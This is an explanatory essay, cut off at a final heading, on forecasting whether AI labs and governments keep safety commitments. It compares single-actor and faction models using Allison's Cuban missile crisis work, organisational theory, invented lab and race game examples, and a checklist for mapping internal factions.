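# Modelling AI labs and governments as divided actors when forecasting safety commitments

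## What it means to treat a lab or a government as one actor

Suppose an AI lab, meaning a company that builds large AI models, has promised to delay the release of its next model until outside testers have finished examining it. Anyone who estimates the probability that the lab will keep this promise has already made an assumption about what "the lab" is. It may mean the chief executive, who made the promise in public and can probably reverse it. It may mean the board, which can in principle dismiss the chief executive, or the investors, who want the revenue the model would bring in. Or it may mean the staff, and then it matters which staff, because the people running the tests can report that they need another month, while the people running the launch have already booked the date.

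The promise is a safety commitment, meaning a stated promise to limit, test, delay or disclose AI development or use, whether voluntary, contractual or legal. Most forecasts of such commitments use a one-actor model (political scientists say "unitary actor"), which treats a lab or a government as having a single set of aims and a single will. A faction model divides the lab or government into factions and derives its behaviour from how they interact. A faction is a group inside an organisation that wants a different outcome on the matter at hand and has some means of affecting it. Engineers who dislike a launch date but can do nothing about it are not a faction, and neither is a powerful department with no opinion on the date. Factions also vary by issue. Two departments that fight every year over the budget may agree completely about testing, and for a forecast about testing they count as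 one.

The one-actor model is attractive because it needs few estimates. A faction model with five groups needs at least ten, since the forecaster must estimate what each group wants and how much it can do about it. Most of these estimates are made from outside the organisation, and their errors can easily outweigh any accuracy gained by modelling the groups separately.

### Three forecasts that look like one

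"Will the lab do what it promises?" runs together three questions: whether anyone makes the commitment, how strict it is, and whether the organisation keeps it. For a commitment of a given strictness, the first and last combine in the ordinary way:

P(made and kept) = P(made) × P(kept, if made)

The strictness of a pledge affects both the chance that a lab makes it and the chance that the lab then keeps it. Take an invented scale from 0 (no outside testing before a model's release) to 10 (the strictest testing). Suppose a forecaster gives a pledge at 8 a 30% chance of being made and, if made, a 40% chance of being kept. The chance of both is 0.30 × 0.40, or 12%. A pledge at 3 might have chances of 80% and 90%, which gives 72%. Readers therefore learn almost nothing from a 72% forecast that the lab will "make and keep a testing commitment" unless the forecaster says which commitment.

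Different people often settle the three questions, too. A chief executive may decide alone to make a promise, lawyers and policy staff may then fix its wording, and a few dozen engineers may determine whether it is carried out. A one-actor model can therefore be good for forecasting whether the promise is made but poor for forecasting whether it is carried out. A commitment can also fail without anyone opposing it. Organisation researchers use "decoupling" for a lasting gap between an organisation's stated policy and what its working units do, and such a gap can open without anybody revoking the policy.

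### The missile crisis, explained three ways

The best-known argument for modelling a government as a divided actor is Graham Allison's *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969). It concerns October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and President Kennedy responded with a naval blockade. Allison argued that most analysts treat a government as one rational decision-maker without noticing that they have chosen a model. He proposed two other models and used all three to explain the blockade. He expanded the article into a book, *Essence of Decision* (1971), and revised it with Philip Zelikow in 1999. Much of the detail comes from a longer 1968 conference version of the article, which has the same title.

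He illustrates the difference with a chess game shown on a screen, where the viewer sees the moves but not who makes them. Most viewers would assume one player with one plan. After several games, though, a viewer might suspect that separate organisations were each moving their own pieces by routine, or that several players with different aims were bargaining over every move.

In the rational account, the state has one set of goals, one list of options and one estimate of the consequences, and it chooses the option that it expects to serve its goals best. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's committee of advisers, the ExCom, considered six options: doing nothing, diplomatic pressure, a secret approach to Castro, invasion, an air strike and a blockade. The blockade was a middle course between inaction and attack. It left the next move to Khrushchev, took place in waters where the American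 navy was far superior, and kept stronger measures available. This explanation is persuasive and may well be right, though incomplete.

Most of the ExCom, Kennedy included, at first preferred a "surgical" air strike on the missile sites alone. The Air Force, which wrote the plan, already had contingency plans for dealing with Castro, and its standard procedures required a plan to guarantee success. It therefore added storage depots, airports and the artillery facing the American base at Guantánamo to the target list, and the number of sorties rose to about 500. According to Allison, the Air Force never studied the smaller strike in detail in the first week, because its estimators had classed the missiles as "mobile" and ruled the strike out. On the organisational account, that classification is partly why the blockade won. When civilian experts looked into it during the second week, they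 found that moving and reassembling a missile took six days, and the surgical strike went back on the list of options.

The third account treats policy as the result of bargaining among officials, each with a job that shapes what he sees and whom he must answer to. Sometimes the result is one that nobody intended. By the end of the first week, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, were backing the blockade, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to bomb. The president had to weigh who was arguing as well as what they argued, and he trusted his brother and McNamara much more than the generals. In this account, the Air Force's discouraging estimate matters because it helped one side of the argument.

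These explanations overlap, and a historian could accept most of all three. For a forecaster, the useful difference is in what would have changed the result. If the state chose the blockade as a single actor, different stakes would have changed its choice. If routines produced the blockade, a better study of the missiles might have been enough to change the result, even with the same stakes and advisers. If officials reached it by bargaining, a different defence secretary could have led to bombing instead.

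In the routines model, the best guide to what an organisation will do tomorrow is what it is doing today. Allison illustrates this with Pearl Harbor. By 7 December 1941 the commander of the Pacific Fleet had received a war warning, news that Japan had changed its codes and reports that its embassies were destroying secret papers. A forecaster who treated the navy as one alert mind would have expected the fleet to be at sea with patrols in the air. Instead, the navy did what it had done on 6 December. The case is striking, but people remember it because it was a disaster. Nobody has counted the warnings that did lead an organisation to break its routine, and without that count the rule is only a sensible starting point.

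Routine can also turn into rivalry between agencies, as the discovery of the missiles in Cuba shows. An intelligence committee decided on 4 October 1962 to send a U-2 spy plane over western Cuba, but the successful flight did not take place until 14 October. In the meantime, the State Department pressed for something less risky, such as drones, and the Air Force and the CIA disputed whose pilot should fly, until Air Force pilots trained on the CIA's aircraft. Officials were worried and had made a real decision to fly, but an observer who treated the government as one actor would have read the ten-day delay as a sign that Washington was not very worried.

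Allison reasonably argues that a crisis handled by a small group under extreme threat is the case most favourable to the rational model, so any trace of routine and bargaining there suggests that more of it goes on elsewhere. But his three models generate hypotheses and do not test them, and an analyst who knows the ending can usually find one that fits. His account of the Cuban blockade line shows how a model can influence both where an analyst looks and what he is likely to find. Participants recalled that Kennedy ordered the line drawn closer to Cuba and got his way over the navy's protests. Allison, expecting organisations to resist, worked out from the position of one boarding and the speed of the ships that the navy had never moved the line, though he conceded that his version was somewhat speculative.

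Later evidence has changed parts of the history. Kennedy had secretly taped the meetings, and the recordings, together with Soviet records, undercut several things that writers in the 1960s took as settled:

- The 1968 paper has an invading force meeting 20,000 Soviet troops. There were about 40,000, with tactical nuclear weapons that Washington did not know were there.
- The rational account has the United States declining to trade away its Jupiter missiles in Turkey, since the middle of a crisis was no time for concessions. Robert Kennedy privately assured the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would go.
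- Memoirs made Robert Kennedy the conscience of the group, the man who opposed a surprise attack. On the tapes of the first day he is raising the case for an invasion.

The last of these ought to worry anyone who builds faction models, because a map of the camps drawn from participants' recollections showed a central figure in the wrong camp, or at least did not show that he had moved. The theory also remained in dispute after it was revised. Bernstein, reviewing the 1999 edition in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, contends that it neither explains the crisis nor resolves some of the original's conceptual problems. Stephen Krasner had complained much earlier that the bargaining account understates the president's power, and Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, concluded that all three models need substantial reformulation.

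### The firm as a coalition

Much of the organisational model came from research on companies. *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics* (Gibbons, 2019) traces the political view of the firm to James March's 1962 paper "The Business Firm as a Political Coalition" and his 1963 book with Richard Cyert, *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*. Cyert and March started from the premise that "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not." In their view, a company is a coalition of people who want different things, and its executive is a broker who cannot simply pay everyone to agree on a common aim. They had the impression that most managers spend more time and energy managing this coalition than dealing with the outside world.

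*Content and process* (2023), a review of research in this tradition, lists several ways a company can keep working without resolving its internal conflict. It can let each department decide its own matters by its own criteria. It can build up slack, meaning spare money and staff, so that fewer demands collide. It can also attend to its goals one at a time. For example, a factory whose sales team wants rush orders and whose production team wants long, steady runs may favour customers in spring and the production line in autumn, without ever deciding which comes first. An outsider who observes the company only once will mistake the goal it is pursuing at that moment for its overall goal.

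Safety does not necessarily lose out when money is short, even though the loss of slack brings its conflict with profit back into the open. *Content and process* describes work by Gaba and Greve (2019) on airlines, where the two goals conflict in the short run because replacing aircraft models that have poor safety records is expensive. Airlines responded more strongly to safety problems when profits were low. The proposed explanation is that a company in trouble prioritises whatever it thinks it needs to survive, and an accident could put a weak airline out of business. Knowing that two goals conflict is therefore not enough to predict which one a company will put first in a bad year.

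Information inside a coalition is also political. Cyert and March expected that a department holding the facts relevant to a decision would slant them, and that the people receiving them would allow for the slant. An outsider reading a company's official account of itself has reason to do the same.

### The terms for bargaining inside an organisation

Gibbons gives the example of a business-school dean who wins a working majority of the faculty by promising to build up strategy and organisation studies at the expense of finance and accounting. The professors who back the dean are a governing coalition, meaning the factions whose combined support currently sets an organisation's policy. The dean's promise is a side payment, something given to a faction in return for accepting an agreement it would otherwise block. Side payments can be money, but inside organisations they are very often policy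 commitments, which, unlike money, become part of the organisation's aims. A commitment made to win a faction's support may last only as long as that support is needed.

A couple thinking of renting a bigger flat can illustrate the remaining terms. The status quo is what happens without an agreement, which here means staying where they are. The landlord wants both signatures, so each of them is a veto player, a person or body who must consent before the status quo can change. She would pay up to 1,200 a month to move and he would pay up to 1,000. Their win-set is the set of agreements that everyone who must consent on their side prefers to the status quo, which here is any rent up to 1,000. Robert Putnam's work on two-level games made the term familiar in the study of international negotiation. A landlord who has spoken only to her and treats the couple as one actor will ask for 1,150 and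 be turned down. If she gives him the parking space, which is worth 100 a month to him and nothing to her, the limit rises to 1,100, which is still too low for the landlord's price. But if their present landlord gives them notice, they can no longer stay where they are, and 1,150 may start to look reasonable to both of them.

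## The one-actor forecast, and when it is enough

A one-actor forecast is worth making even for an organisation known to be divided, because it gives a baseline for judging more complicated forecasts. The forecaster works out whether keeping the commitment would serve the organisation's aims, given what rivals may do, and turns the answer into a probability. The forecaster then considers whether divisions inside the organisation could change that probability enough to matter.

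### Two labs and a promise

In an invented example, two labs have each promised to hold back new models until outside testers finish with them. While both keep the promise, each earns 10 units a quarter. If only one breaks it, that lab earns 14 that quarter because it reaches customers first, and the other earns less than 4. If both break it, each earns 4.

If the labs expected to face this choice only once, each would do better by breaking the promise, whatever the other did. A lasting rivalry changes this, because a breach today costs something tomorrow. Suppose each lab keeps the promise for as long as the other does and races for good after the first breach. The discount factor, written δ, is what a payoff next quarter is worth today, so at δ = 0.9 a lab values 10 next quarter as much as 9 now. Keeping the promise for ever is worth

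10 + 10δ + 10δ² + ... = 10 / (1 − δ)

and breaking it brings 14 now and 4 in every later quarter, which is worth

14 + 4δ / (1 − δ)

Keeping is at least as good as breaking when the first expression is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives 10 ≥ 14 − 10δ, or

δ ≥ (14 − 10) / (14 − 4) = 0.4

At δ = 0.5, a lab gets 20 from keeping the promise and 18 from breaking it. At δ = 0.3, it gets 14.3 from keeping it and 15.7 from breaking it, so it breaks the promise.

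A company that discounts the future at 10% a year has a quarterly discount factor of about 0.98, well above the 0.4 threshold. But δ also has to include the chance that the game continues into the next quarter. If a lab thinks there is only a 40% chance that the race will still be open in three months, because someone may have won it or a government may have stepped in, its effective δ is 0.98 × 0.4, or 0.39, and it gains more from a breach than from restraint. A forecaster who expects the race to end soon should therefore expect less of promises between labs. Slow detection also raises the δ needed for restraint. If a breach stays hidden for n quarters, the condition becomes δⁿ ≥ 0.4, which requires a δ of 0.63 for two quarters and 0.80 for four. A lab whose leaders expect to lose their jobs may discount the future even more heavily.

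Meeting the threshold makes lasting restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Mutual racing is also stable, since neither lab gains by being the only one to hold back. So the forecaster still has to use judgement. If she gives a 75% chance that both labs are above the threshold, an 80% chance that they keep an existing promise if they are, and a 10% chance if they aren't, her forecast that they keep it is 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.10, or about 63%.

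### What the published race models assume

Researchers have built much more elaborate models of the AI race, and the best-known ones also treat each competitor as a single actor. An early example is *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman circulated in 2013 and published in 2016. In it, several teams race to build the first transformative AI, and each chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win somewhere in between, depending on how hostile the teams are.

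Suppose the teams can see one another's capability and one leads by 0.3. If each team thinks a rival's victory is no better than a disaster, the leader can't raise its safety level above 0.3 without being overtaken by a reckless rival. If each team values a rival's safe victory half as much as its own, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6. More teams and more hostility can both increase the danger. More surprisingly, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities.

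Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn reach a similar conclusion about the number of competitors in a 2026 working paper on companies racing to build artificial general intelligence. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, each firm in their model divides its resources between speed and safety, and the share going to speed rises as more firms enter. Firms may keep racing even when they expect artificial general intelligence to do more harm than good, since a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. Restricting firms' resources does not always help, because when only a few are racing, extra resources can improve safety by letting them invest in both speed and safety.

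The same model gives some support to safety commitments. If one company can convincingly commit itself to moving slowly, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. But the commitment is convincing only if someone inside the company has the power to bind it and rivals believe that person will still have that power next year.

Governments face a similar choice in the model that Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use to assess a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every economically relevant domain. Two states choose once between pausing and racing. If the winner has raced, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. C is the cost of losing control of the AI, measured against a safe win worth 1. If its rival pauses, a state should pause as well when

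C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

Here W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and s is the safety level of a state that races, set at 0.85. P is the state's chance of winning if both do the same thing, and B is the boost it gets from racing. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology (B = 1.5), the threshold is about 1.6. The corresponding formula for pausing while the rival races gives about 8.9. Below 1.6 the only stable outcome is a race, and above 8.9 both states pause. Between those values either outcome is stable, and trust between the states determines which one occurs. When one state is well ahead, there is also a region where the leader pauses and the laggard races.

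A state's decision depends on how bad it thinks a loss of control would be, and Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly see it as serious. Their evidence includes expert letters, opinion polls and government action, such as President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Both presidents led the same country and faced much the same technology, so it is hard to read the order as a measure of how bad "the United States" thinks a loss of control would be. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out politics inside each state, and point out that a governing party trying to keep the presidency may prefer short-term policies that conflict with the country's long-term interest.

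### An agreement that runs out

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies how long a pause between two rival countries could last. One country starts six months behind the other, and both stop developing more capable AI. Their computing power keeps growing, so the later a secret programme began, the less time it would need to reach the capability level at which the leader paused. In the main example, it would need 12 months if it began at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began a year in, and 5.7 months if it began two years in.

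Each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that breaks out secretly and meets no response gets 3.2, while one that waits as its rival advances gets 0.6. If monitors catch the cheat in time, the other country restarts and both fall back to 1.0. Cheating therefore stops paying once the chance of timely detection reaches

(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) = 32%

This is the same fraction as in the game between two labs, with the chance of getting caught in place of the discount factor. A 32% chance is a modest standard, but meeting it costs more as the catch-up time shrinks, because monitors have less time to find anything. After month 18.9, the necessary monitoring would cost each country more than it gains from cooperating. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last until month 31.8. If it costs twice as much, the agreement cannot start.

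These dates depend on what each government wants. Gan describes the national values as illustrative and says that no evidence guides the two most important, the value of survival and the extra value of strategic control. In the main example, the extra value of strategic control is 4. If it is 5 for the follower and nothing else changes, the same formulas give an end to the agreement at about month 11. A change of government could plausibly raise the value that much. Gan also lists as a limitation that the model does not solve for the behaviour of governments and their domestic labs together.

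Both models are useful for finding which conditions would make an agreement hold. But someone who wants a probability has to supply the inputs, and internal politics affects those inputs.

Games with human players give a rough idea of what happens when those inputs are people. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' recollections of 43 rounds of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which teams play governments and AI companies. The company teams usually ended up racing. They stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally, which is about what a one-actor model of a company would predict. American elections repeatedly disrupted long-term strategy, while China was generally more consistent. That consistency may come more from the players than from China, since people who know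 little about a government's internal politics will probably play it as one actor. Forecasters can use these recollections to decide what to investigate, but not to estimate a probability.

### When a divided organisation still behaves as one

A forecaster can quickly test whether divisions matter by repeating the one-actor forecast for each person who might be in charge. In the game between two labs, suppose the head of sales thinks breaking the promise would bring in 20 in the first quarter, while the general counsel, who expects lawsuits, thinks it would bring in 12. The head of sales would keep the promise if the discount factor were at least (20 − 10) / (20 − 4), or 0.63, and the general counsel would keep it if the discount factor were at least (12 − 10) / (12 − 4), or 0.25. At 0.8 both would keep it, so the forecaster can ignore their disagreement. At 0.5 only the general counsel would,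 so the forecaster needs to know which of them will get their way.

An organisation may behave as though it had one mind even when the people in it want different things. Christopher Achen argued this in a 1988 conference paper, "A State with Bureaucratic Politics Is Representable as a Unitary Rational Actor". "Representable" means that, under the right conditions, officials can disagree as much as they like and still produce the choices that a single consistent decision-maker would have made.

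Fixed weights are the simplest such condition. Imagine a lab where three departments rate each option for a testing pledge from 0 to 10, and each department's opinion counts for a constant share of the decision:

| Option | Product (weight 0.5) | Safety (0.3) | Legal (0.2) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the pledge | 2 | 10 | 7 | 5.4 |
| Soften it | 6 | 5 | 8 | 6.1 |
| Drop it | 9 | 0 | 1 | 4.7 |

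The totals rank the options consistently, so an outsider who had never heard of the three departments could predict this lab well by treating it as one actor that slightly prefers a softer pledge. The outsider would have to infer that preference from what the lab has done before, because people at the lab may never have announced it. The most powerful department would rather drop the pledge altogether, so interviews with the head of product would give the wrong answer.

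Modelling one actor is also enough when a leader can decide the matter alone and dismiss anyone who resists. In that case, the forecaster should model the leader. It is enough too when the people involved agree on the issue at hand, even if they disagree bitterly about everything else.

Side payments can also make the one-actor forecast accurate, if the parties can enforce them. Suppose a pledge is worth 6 to a lab's policy team, while the product team would lose 4. The policy team can transfer budget or headcount worth 5 to the product team, which leaves both better off, and the pledge goes through. When such bargains are enforceable, an organisation tends to choose whatever is worth most to its factions in total, as a single owner would. If the product team suspects that it will never receive the transfer, it will block the pledge, and the total no longer predicts the outcome.

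Majority voting works too when the options lie along one line and each voter prefers options closer to their own favourite. For example, a board might have five members who favour testing at 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9 on the strictness scale. A proposal of 5 beats any stricter one with the votes of the members at 2, 3 and 5, and any looser one with the votes of those at 5, 8 and 9, so the board acts like one person who wants 5. This is still true if someone at 7 replaces the member at 9, because the middle member is the same. But if someone at 4 replaces the member at 8, the new member is in the middle, and the board acts like a person who wants 4.

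### When no single will fits

Majority voting can also produce behaviour that no consistent person would show. Suppose three equally powerful factions rank the options for a pledge as follows, from best to worst:

- Safety: keep, soften, drop
- Policy: soften, drop, keep
- Product: drop, keep, soften

Each of these rankings is reasonable. The policy staff want a pledge they can defend, and would rather have none than a strict one that the lab might publicly fail to meet. The product staff would prefer no pledge, but if there must be one, they want clear rules, because a vague pledge would lead to an argument at every launch.

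Keep beats soften with the votes of safety and product, soften beats drop with the votes of safety and policy, and drop beats keep with the votes of policy and product. Every option loses to another by two votes to one, so the lab as a whole has no favourite, and the result depends on the order of the votes. If the first vote is between keep and soften, keep wins and then loses to drop. If it is between soften and drop, soften wins and then loses to keep. Whoever sets the agenda can get any of the three results, so a forecaster would do better to find out who that is than to spend more time estimating what "the lab" wants.

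Such cycles are probably uncommon. If three voters were each equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, a cycle would arise in 12 of 216 combinations, or about 6% of the time. A cycle among these three options requires at least one faction to rank the compromise last, as the product staff do here.

Shifting weights are likely to be a more frequent problem. If a serious accident raised the safety department's weight in the table to 0.5 and cut the product department's to 0.3, keeping the pledge would score 7.0, softening it 5.9 and dropping it 2.9. The lab's choice would change even though every department's opinions stayed the same, and a forecaster who had fitted a single set of aims to the lab's past behaviour would miss the change. Weights can also vary by topic. Lawyers may have little say over a launch date but almost complete control over what the company publishes about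 its tests. A forecaster can handle this with a separate one-actor model for each topic, but if the weights change over time, she has to know what changes them.

The remaining trouble comes from units that carry out the policy and know things their leaders do not. Leaders may sincerely intend to keep a pledge that requires three teams to do their part, but if each team independently has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all three do is 73%. Dividing the work can raise the forecast, though, when only one team needs to succeed. Bendor and Hammond point to the American navy's Polaris missile programme, in which several teams worked independently on the same key component so that a failure by one would not hold up the whole programme. If any one of three teams is enough and each independently has a 60% chance of success, the chance of overall success is 1 − 0.4³, or 94%.

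A model that treats leaders and staff as one actor leaves out how leaders check what staff are doing. Bendor and Moe (1985) made this objection to an economic theory of regulation that combined politicians and bureaucrats, and so could not include oversight or budgeting. Brehm and Gates (2015), in *Bureaucratic Politics Arising from, Not Defined by, a Principal-Agency Dyad*, prefer to start from individuals for the related reason that the mechanisms are then clear and verifiable. They grant that an observer can learn a great deal about an agency's overall performance by treating it as a whole, though this hides its internal conflicts.

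### The leader's hand

Some critics thought Allison had greatly overstated the importance of internal bargaining. Stephen Krasner argued in 1972 that a president chooses the people who run the departments, decides which of them to listen to and can overrule any of them. The officials who appear to bargain over policy are therefore often arguing in front of the person who picked them, and he may have picked them because they agreed with him. Krasner also worried that if the bureaucracy produces policy, voters have nobody to hold responsible for it. Robert Art's 1973 critique likewise held that the bargaining account gives too little weight to the president and to the general outlook that senior officials share across departments.

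A strong objection to many faction models is that one person may control all the factions. An outsider may carefully map a lab's safety, product and policy camps without noticing that the chief executive appointed all three heads and could replace them next week. In that case the map shows how the chief executive has arranged the company, and modelling the camps separately adds little.

Krasner acknowledged that the independence of bureaucracies depends on how much attention the president pays. This matters for forecasting because commitments differ in how much attention they attract. A chief executive will know if the lab is about to break a public promise to delay its flagship model, but may have no idea that a team has missed the deadline for publishing a technical report on it. A one-actor forecast may be enough for the delay, while a forecast about the report probably needs to include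 the people who write it. Also, a leader who could in theory dismiss the head of safety may put up with a good deal of resistance if half the department would leave too. Krasner and Art were writing about American presidents, who have unusually direct control over their appointees, so their argument applies less well to a coalition government or a lab whose board can dismiss the chief executive.

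### A better single actor

A one-actor forecast may also fail because its single actor was too crude. Bendor and Hammond argue that Allison's rational model is so simple that nobody should have expected it to perform well. Its actor seems to pursue mainly one goal, decides at one moment and faces no uncertainty, and the model mostly leaves out how an opponent would respond. A rational government can have several goals, weigh the present against the future and try to guess its rival's next move. In their view, the conclusion that some readers draw from Allison's book, that one-actor models cannot explain the missile crisis, is "not well founded".

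Inconsistent behaviour, in particular, is weaker evidence of factions than it looks. Bendor and Hammond describe an official with two options, who becomes more inclined to repeat whatever has just worked and less inclined to repeat what has just failed. If the options succeed with probabilities p and q, then under their simple learning rule the official uses the first one in the long run for this share of the time:

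(1 − q) / [(1 − p) + (1 − q)]

Suppose an official chooses between two options that succeed 80% and 60% of the time, repeating a choice after it succeeds and switching after it fails. The official will choose the better option two-thirds of the time but never settle on it, and an observer could easily mistake the switching for a struggle between two camps. Choices can also vary in a game where one side decides whether to inspect closely and the other whether to cheat. Each side does best by keeping its choice partly random, because the other would exploit a predictable one. A lab that inspects its contractors closely in some months and casually in others may therefore have a single, sensible policy.

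Behavior that follows a fixed rule can also look like a change of mind. Disaster relief can follow the same routine every time and still be hard to predict, because disasters are hard to predict. Similarly, if a lab has a rule that doubles the testing period whenever a model passes a certain score, its delays will look erratic to outsiders, who may think the safety team won an internal dispute when there was none. Poor coordination doesn't prove that people want different things either. A large group with identical goals can still fail because nobody told the right person in time. For these reasons, it makes sense to add a second goal, a source of uncertainty or a known rule to the single actor before dividing it into five.

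None of this shows that organisations really are single actors. Bendor and Hammond say that organisations and their leaders do disagree about objectives on most important issues. They object that Allison compared a weak version of the one-actor model with richer versions of others, which leaves open how well a good one-actor model would have done. A forecaster can avoid this problem by giving the one-actor and divided-actor models the same information and comparing their predictions.

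### Does competition leave only one kind of lab?

Some critics of AI companies defend the one-actor model on economic grounds. Only profit-driven technology companies and very large investors can fund a frontier lab, and they will not spend billions on a model that the lab might decline to release for altruistic reasons. A lab that holds back too often loses its funding, then its computing power and best researchers, and a less scrupulous lab takes its place. The labs that remain at the frontier therefore behave like profit-maximisers, whatever their staff believe.

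Two cases support this argument. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, its main backer, Microsoft, offered to hire him and any staff who wanted to follow, and within days he had his job back. OpenAI had also promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on the control of superintelligence, and the team reportedly did not get it. A forecaster who knew who supplied the money and the chips, but nothing about anyone's opinions, might have done well in both cases. On this view, a lab keeps a safety policy only until doing so means giving up a lot of money or computing power. Detailed knowledge of the safety camp inside the lab then adds nothing to the forecast, because that camp wins only when the lab has little to give up.

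This is quite plausible as a description of long-run pressure, but it is less helpful for forecasting the next six months. A lab that has just raised a lot of money can disappoint its investors for some time before it has to leave the frontier, and its leaders have room to do what they like in the meantime. In the OpenAI case, money may explain why Altman came back, but it does not explain why the board dismissed him. Anyone forecasting in October 2023 would have wanted to know that the board might do so.

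A second difficulty is that the goal of maximising profit often doesn't determine what a company will do. A strict testing pledge delays revenue but may also reassure corporate customers and regulators, and nobody can say with much confidence which effect is larger. The sales staff and the lawyers will disagree about this. Even if they all sincerely want the company to make money, its choice depends on whose estimate prevails, so the forecaster still has to ask about factions.

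The argument can also become impossible to refute, because its supporters can explain any broken promise by the profit motive and any kept one by saying it required little sacrifice or was good publicity. At least one writer who regards lab safety work as a thin cover for the pursuit of power reconsidered somewhat after Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon over the terms for military use of its models, though he expected the company's position not to hold. To forecast with the theory, one has to estimate how much sacrifice a promise requires before knowing whether the lab kept it. Used this way, the theory gives a sensible starting point. A lab is probably more likely to keep a promise to let a safety team use 5% of its chips than a promise to delay every release by two months, since time matters a great deal in a race and the lab can usually buy more chips.

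### A checklist before splitting the actor

1. Write down the commitment, how strict it is and the date by which it will be clear whether the organisation has kept it. Make the one-actor forecast, and note which input affects it most.
2. Repeat the forecast twice, giving the organisation the aims of each of the two most opposed groups in turn. If the results are within about ten percentage points of each other, keep one actor.
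3. Find out whether one person can decide this matter, is paying attention to it and can afford to dismiss those who resist. If so, model that person.
4. If a board or committee decides by majority, check whether the options lie on one line. If they do, model the middle member, and check that the same person will still be in the middle on the date in question. If some group prefers both extremes to the compromise, find out who sets the agenda.
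5. Look at how the organisation has settled similar questions before. If the balance between its groups has been steady, infer a single set of aims from those decisions and ignore what its leaders say about their values.
6. Look for anything that could change that balance before the date, such as an election, a funding round, an accident or a new board. If one is likely and the answer to item 2 was a wide gap, split the actor.
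7. Ask who has to carry out the commitment and what they know that their leaders do not. Where the leaders cannot easily check the work, use one actor to forecast whether the organisation makes the promise and model the working units separately to forecast whether it keeps it.

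## Finding the factions, what they want and what power they have

To find the factions, it works better to start from the decision and list the people who could change the outcome than to start from an organisation chart. The chart shows many departments that aren't factions on that decision and leaves out some influential people.

Take an invented lab that may promise outside testing before it releases its next model. The question is how strict the promised testing will be, on the scale from 0 to 10. The forecaster lists everyone who fits at least one of these descriptions:

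- They must approve the pledge. This means the chief executive, and also the board if the lab's rules require its consent.
- They must carry it out, like the engineers who would prepare the model for the testers and the launch team that would have to wait.
- They could leave or leak. Senior safety researchers can do either, since rival labs would be glad to hire them.
- They control money, computing power or access to the leader. This brings in the finance director, the cloud company that supplies the chips and the chief of staff who decides what reaches the chief executive's desk.

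The forecaster writes beside each name what that person or group wants on this decision and what they could do to get it. The cloud company does not care how the lab tests its models as long as the lab pays its bills, so it comes off the list. The finance director and the launch team both want the model out quickly, so they become one group, product. The testing engineers want the same strict testing as the safety researchers, so those two also become one group. The board and the chief of staff have always followed the chief executive on testing, so they join her, which leaves three factions.

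It helps to record why each member of a merged group wants what it wants. Lawyers who fear lawsuits may back strict testing alongside researchers who fear accidents, but a law protecting labs from lawsuits would split them.

### Where the evidence comes from

Charters, bylaws and statutes are the natural place to find who must approve a decision, but people with formal authority may have little real power. Rhodes (1994), in *Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?*, cites the complaint of Fred Korth, an American navy secretary in the early 1960s, that his job was like being in the cab of a huge truck and finding that the steering wheel controlled nothing, because people down below were driving. Admiral Rickover, who ran the navy's nuclear reactor programme, formally had superiors in the Pentagon, but his support in Congress protected him from them for years, and he had a large say in the careers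 of submarine officers. A good way to check someone's authority is to find a time when they refused something and see what happened next.

Budgets, headcount and allocations of computing power are better evidence of what a group can do because they are hard to fake. They tend to be out of date, though, since a budget reflects the previous year's disputes. They may also list resources that the group never receives.

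Departures show that somebody cared about a decision, and often that they expected to lose, although people also leave for better pay and claim to have left on principle. In 1980 Cyrus Vance, the American secretary of state, opposed a military mission to rescue the hostages in Iran. *Policy Perspectives on National Security and Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Redd and Mintz, 2013) draws on an account in which his deputy was alone in arguing against the plan at one meeting, and Vance's own objections later met "a deafening silence". Vance resigned and the mission went ahead. His resignation was a sign of the State Department's weakness. A threat to leave can give a faction power, but the faction usually has less power once its leader has gone.

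Testimony and memoirs are often the only evidence of who argued for what in a closed meeting. Witnesses tend to remember themselves as more important or more sensible than they were, as tapes showed Robert Kennedy did. An oath discourages outright lies but does less to prevent selective memory. A statement that damages the witness's own side is stronger evidence than one that flatters it.

People leak documents for a purpose. During President Obama's review of Afghan strategy in 2009, someone leaked General Stanley McChrystal's request for 40,000 more troops. The National Interest's *"Option C" and Other Gimmicks* (2013) discusses the leak and how advisers can arrange a president's options to favour a particular choice. A leaked document may be genuine and still give a false picture, because the leaker chose it and kept others back. The timing of a leak can be more informative than its contents,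 since people who are winning an argument in private have less reason to make it public.

Contradictory public statements are weaker evidence of factions than any of these. Casler and Jost (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, found that poor internal institutions can garble the signals a government sends. They studied India's negotiations with China in 1962 and with Pakistan in 1965, using sources from six countries. If a lab's policy staff and its engineers describe a testing pledge differently, they may be fighting over it, or one group may be working from an old draft.

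### Does the job tell you what the person wants?

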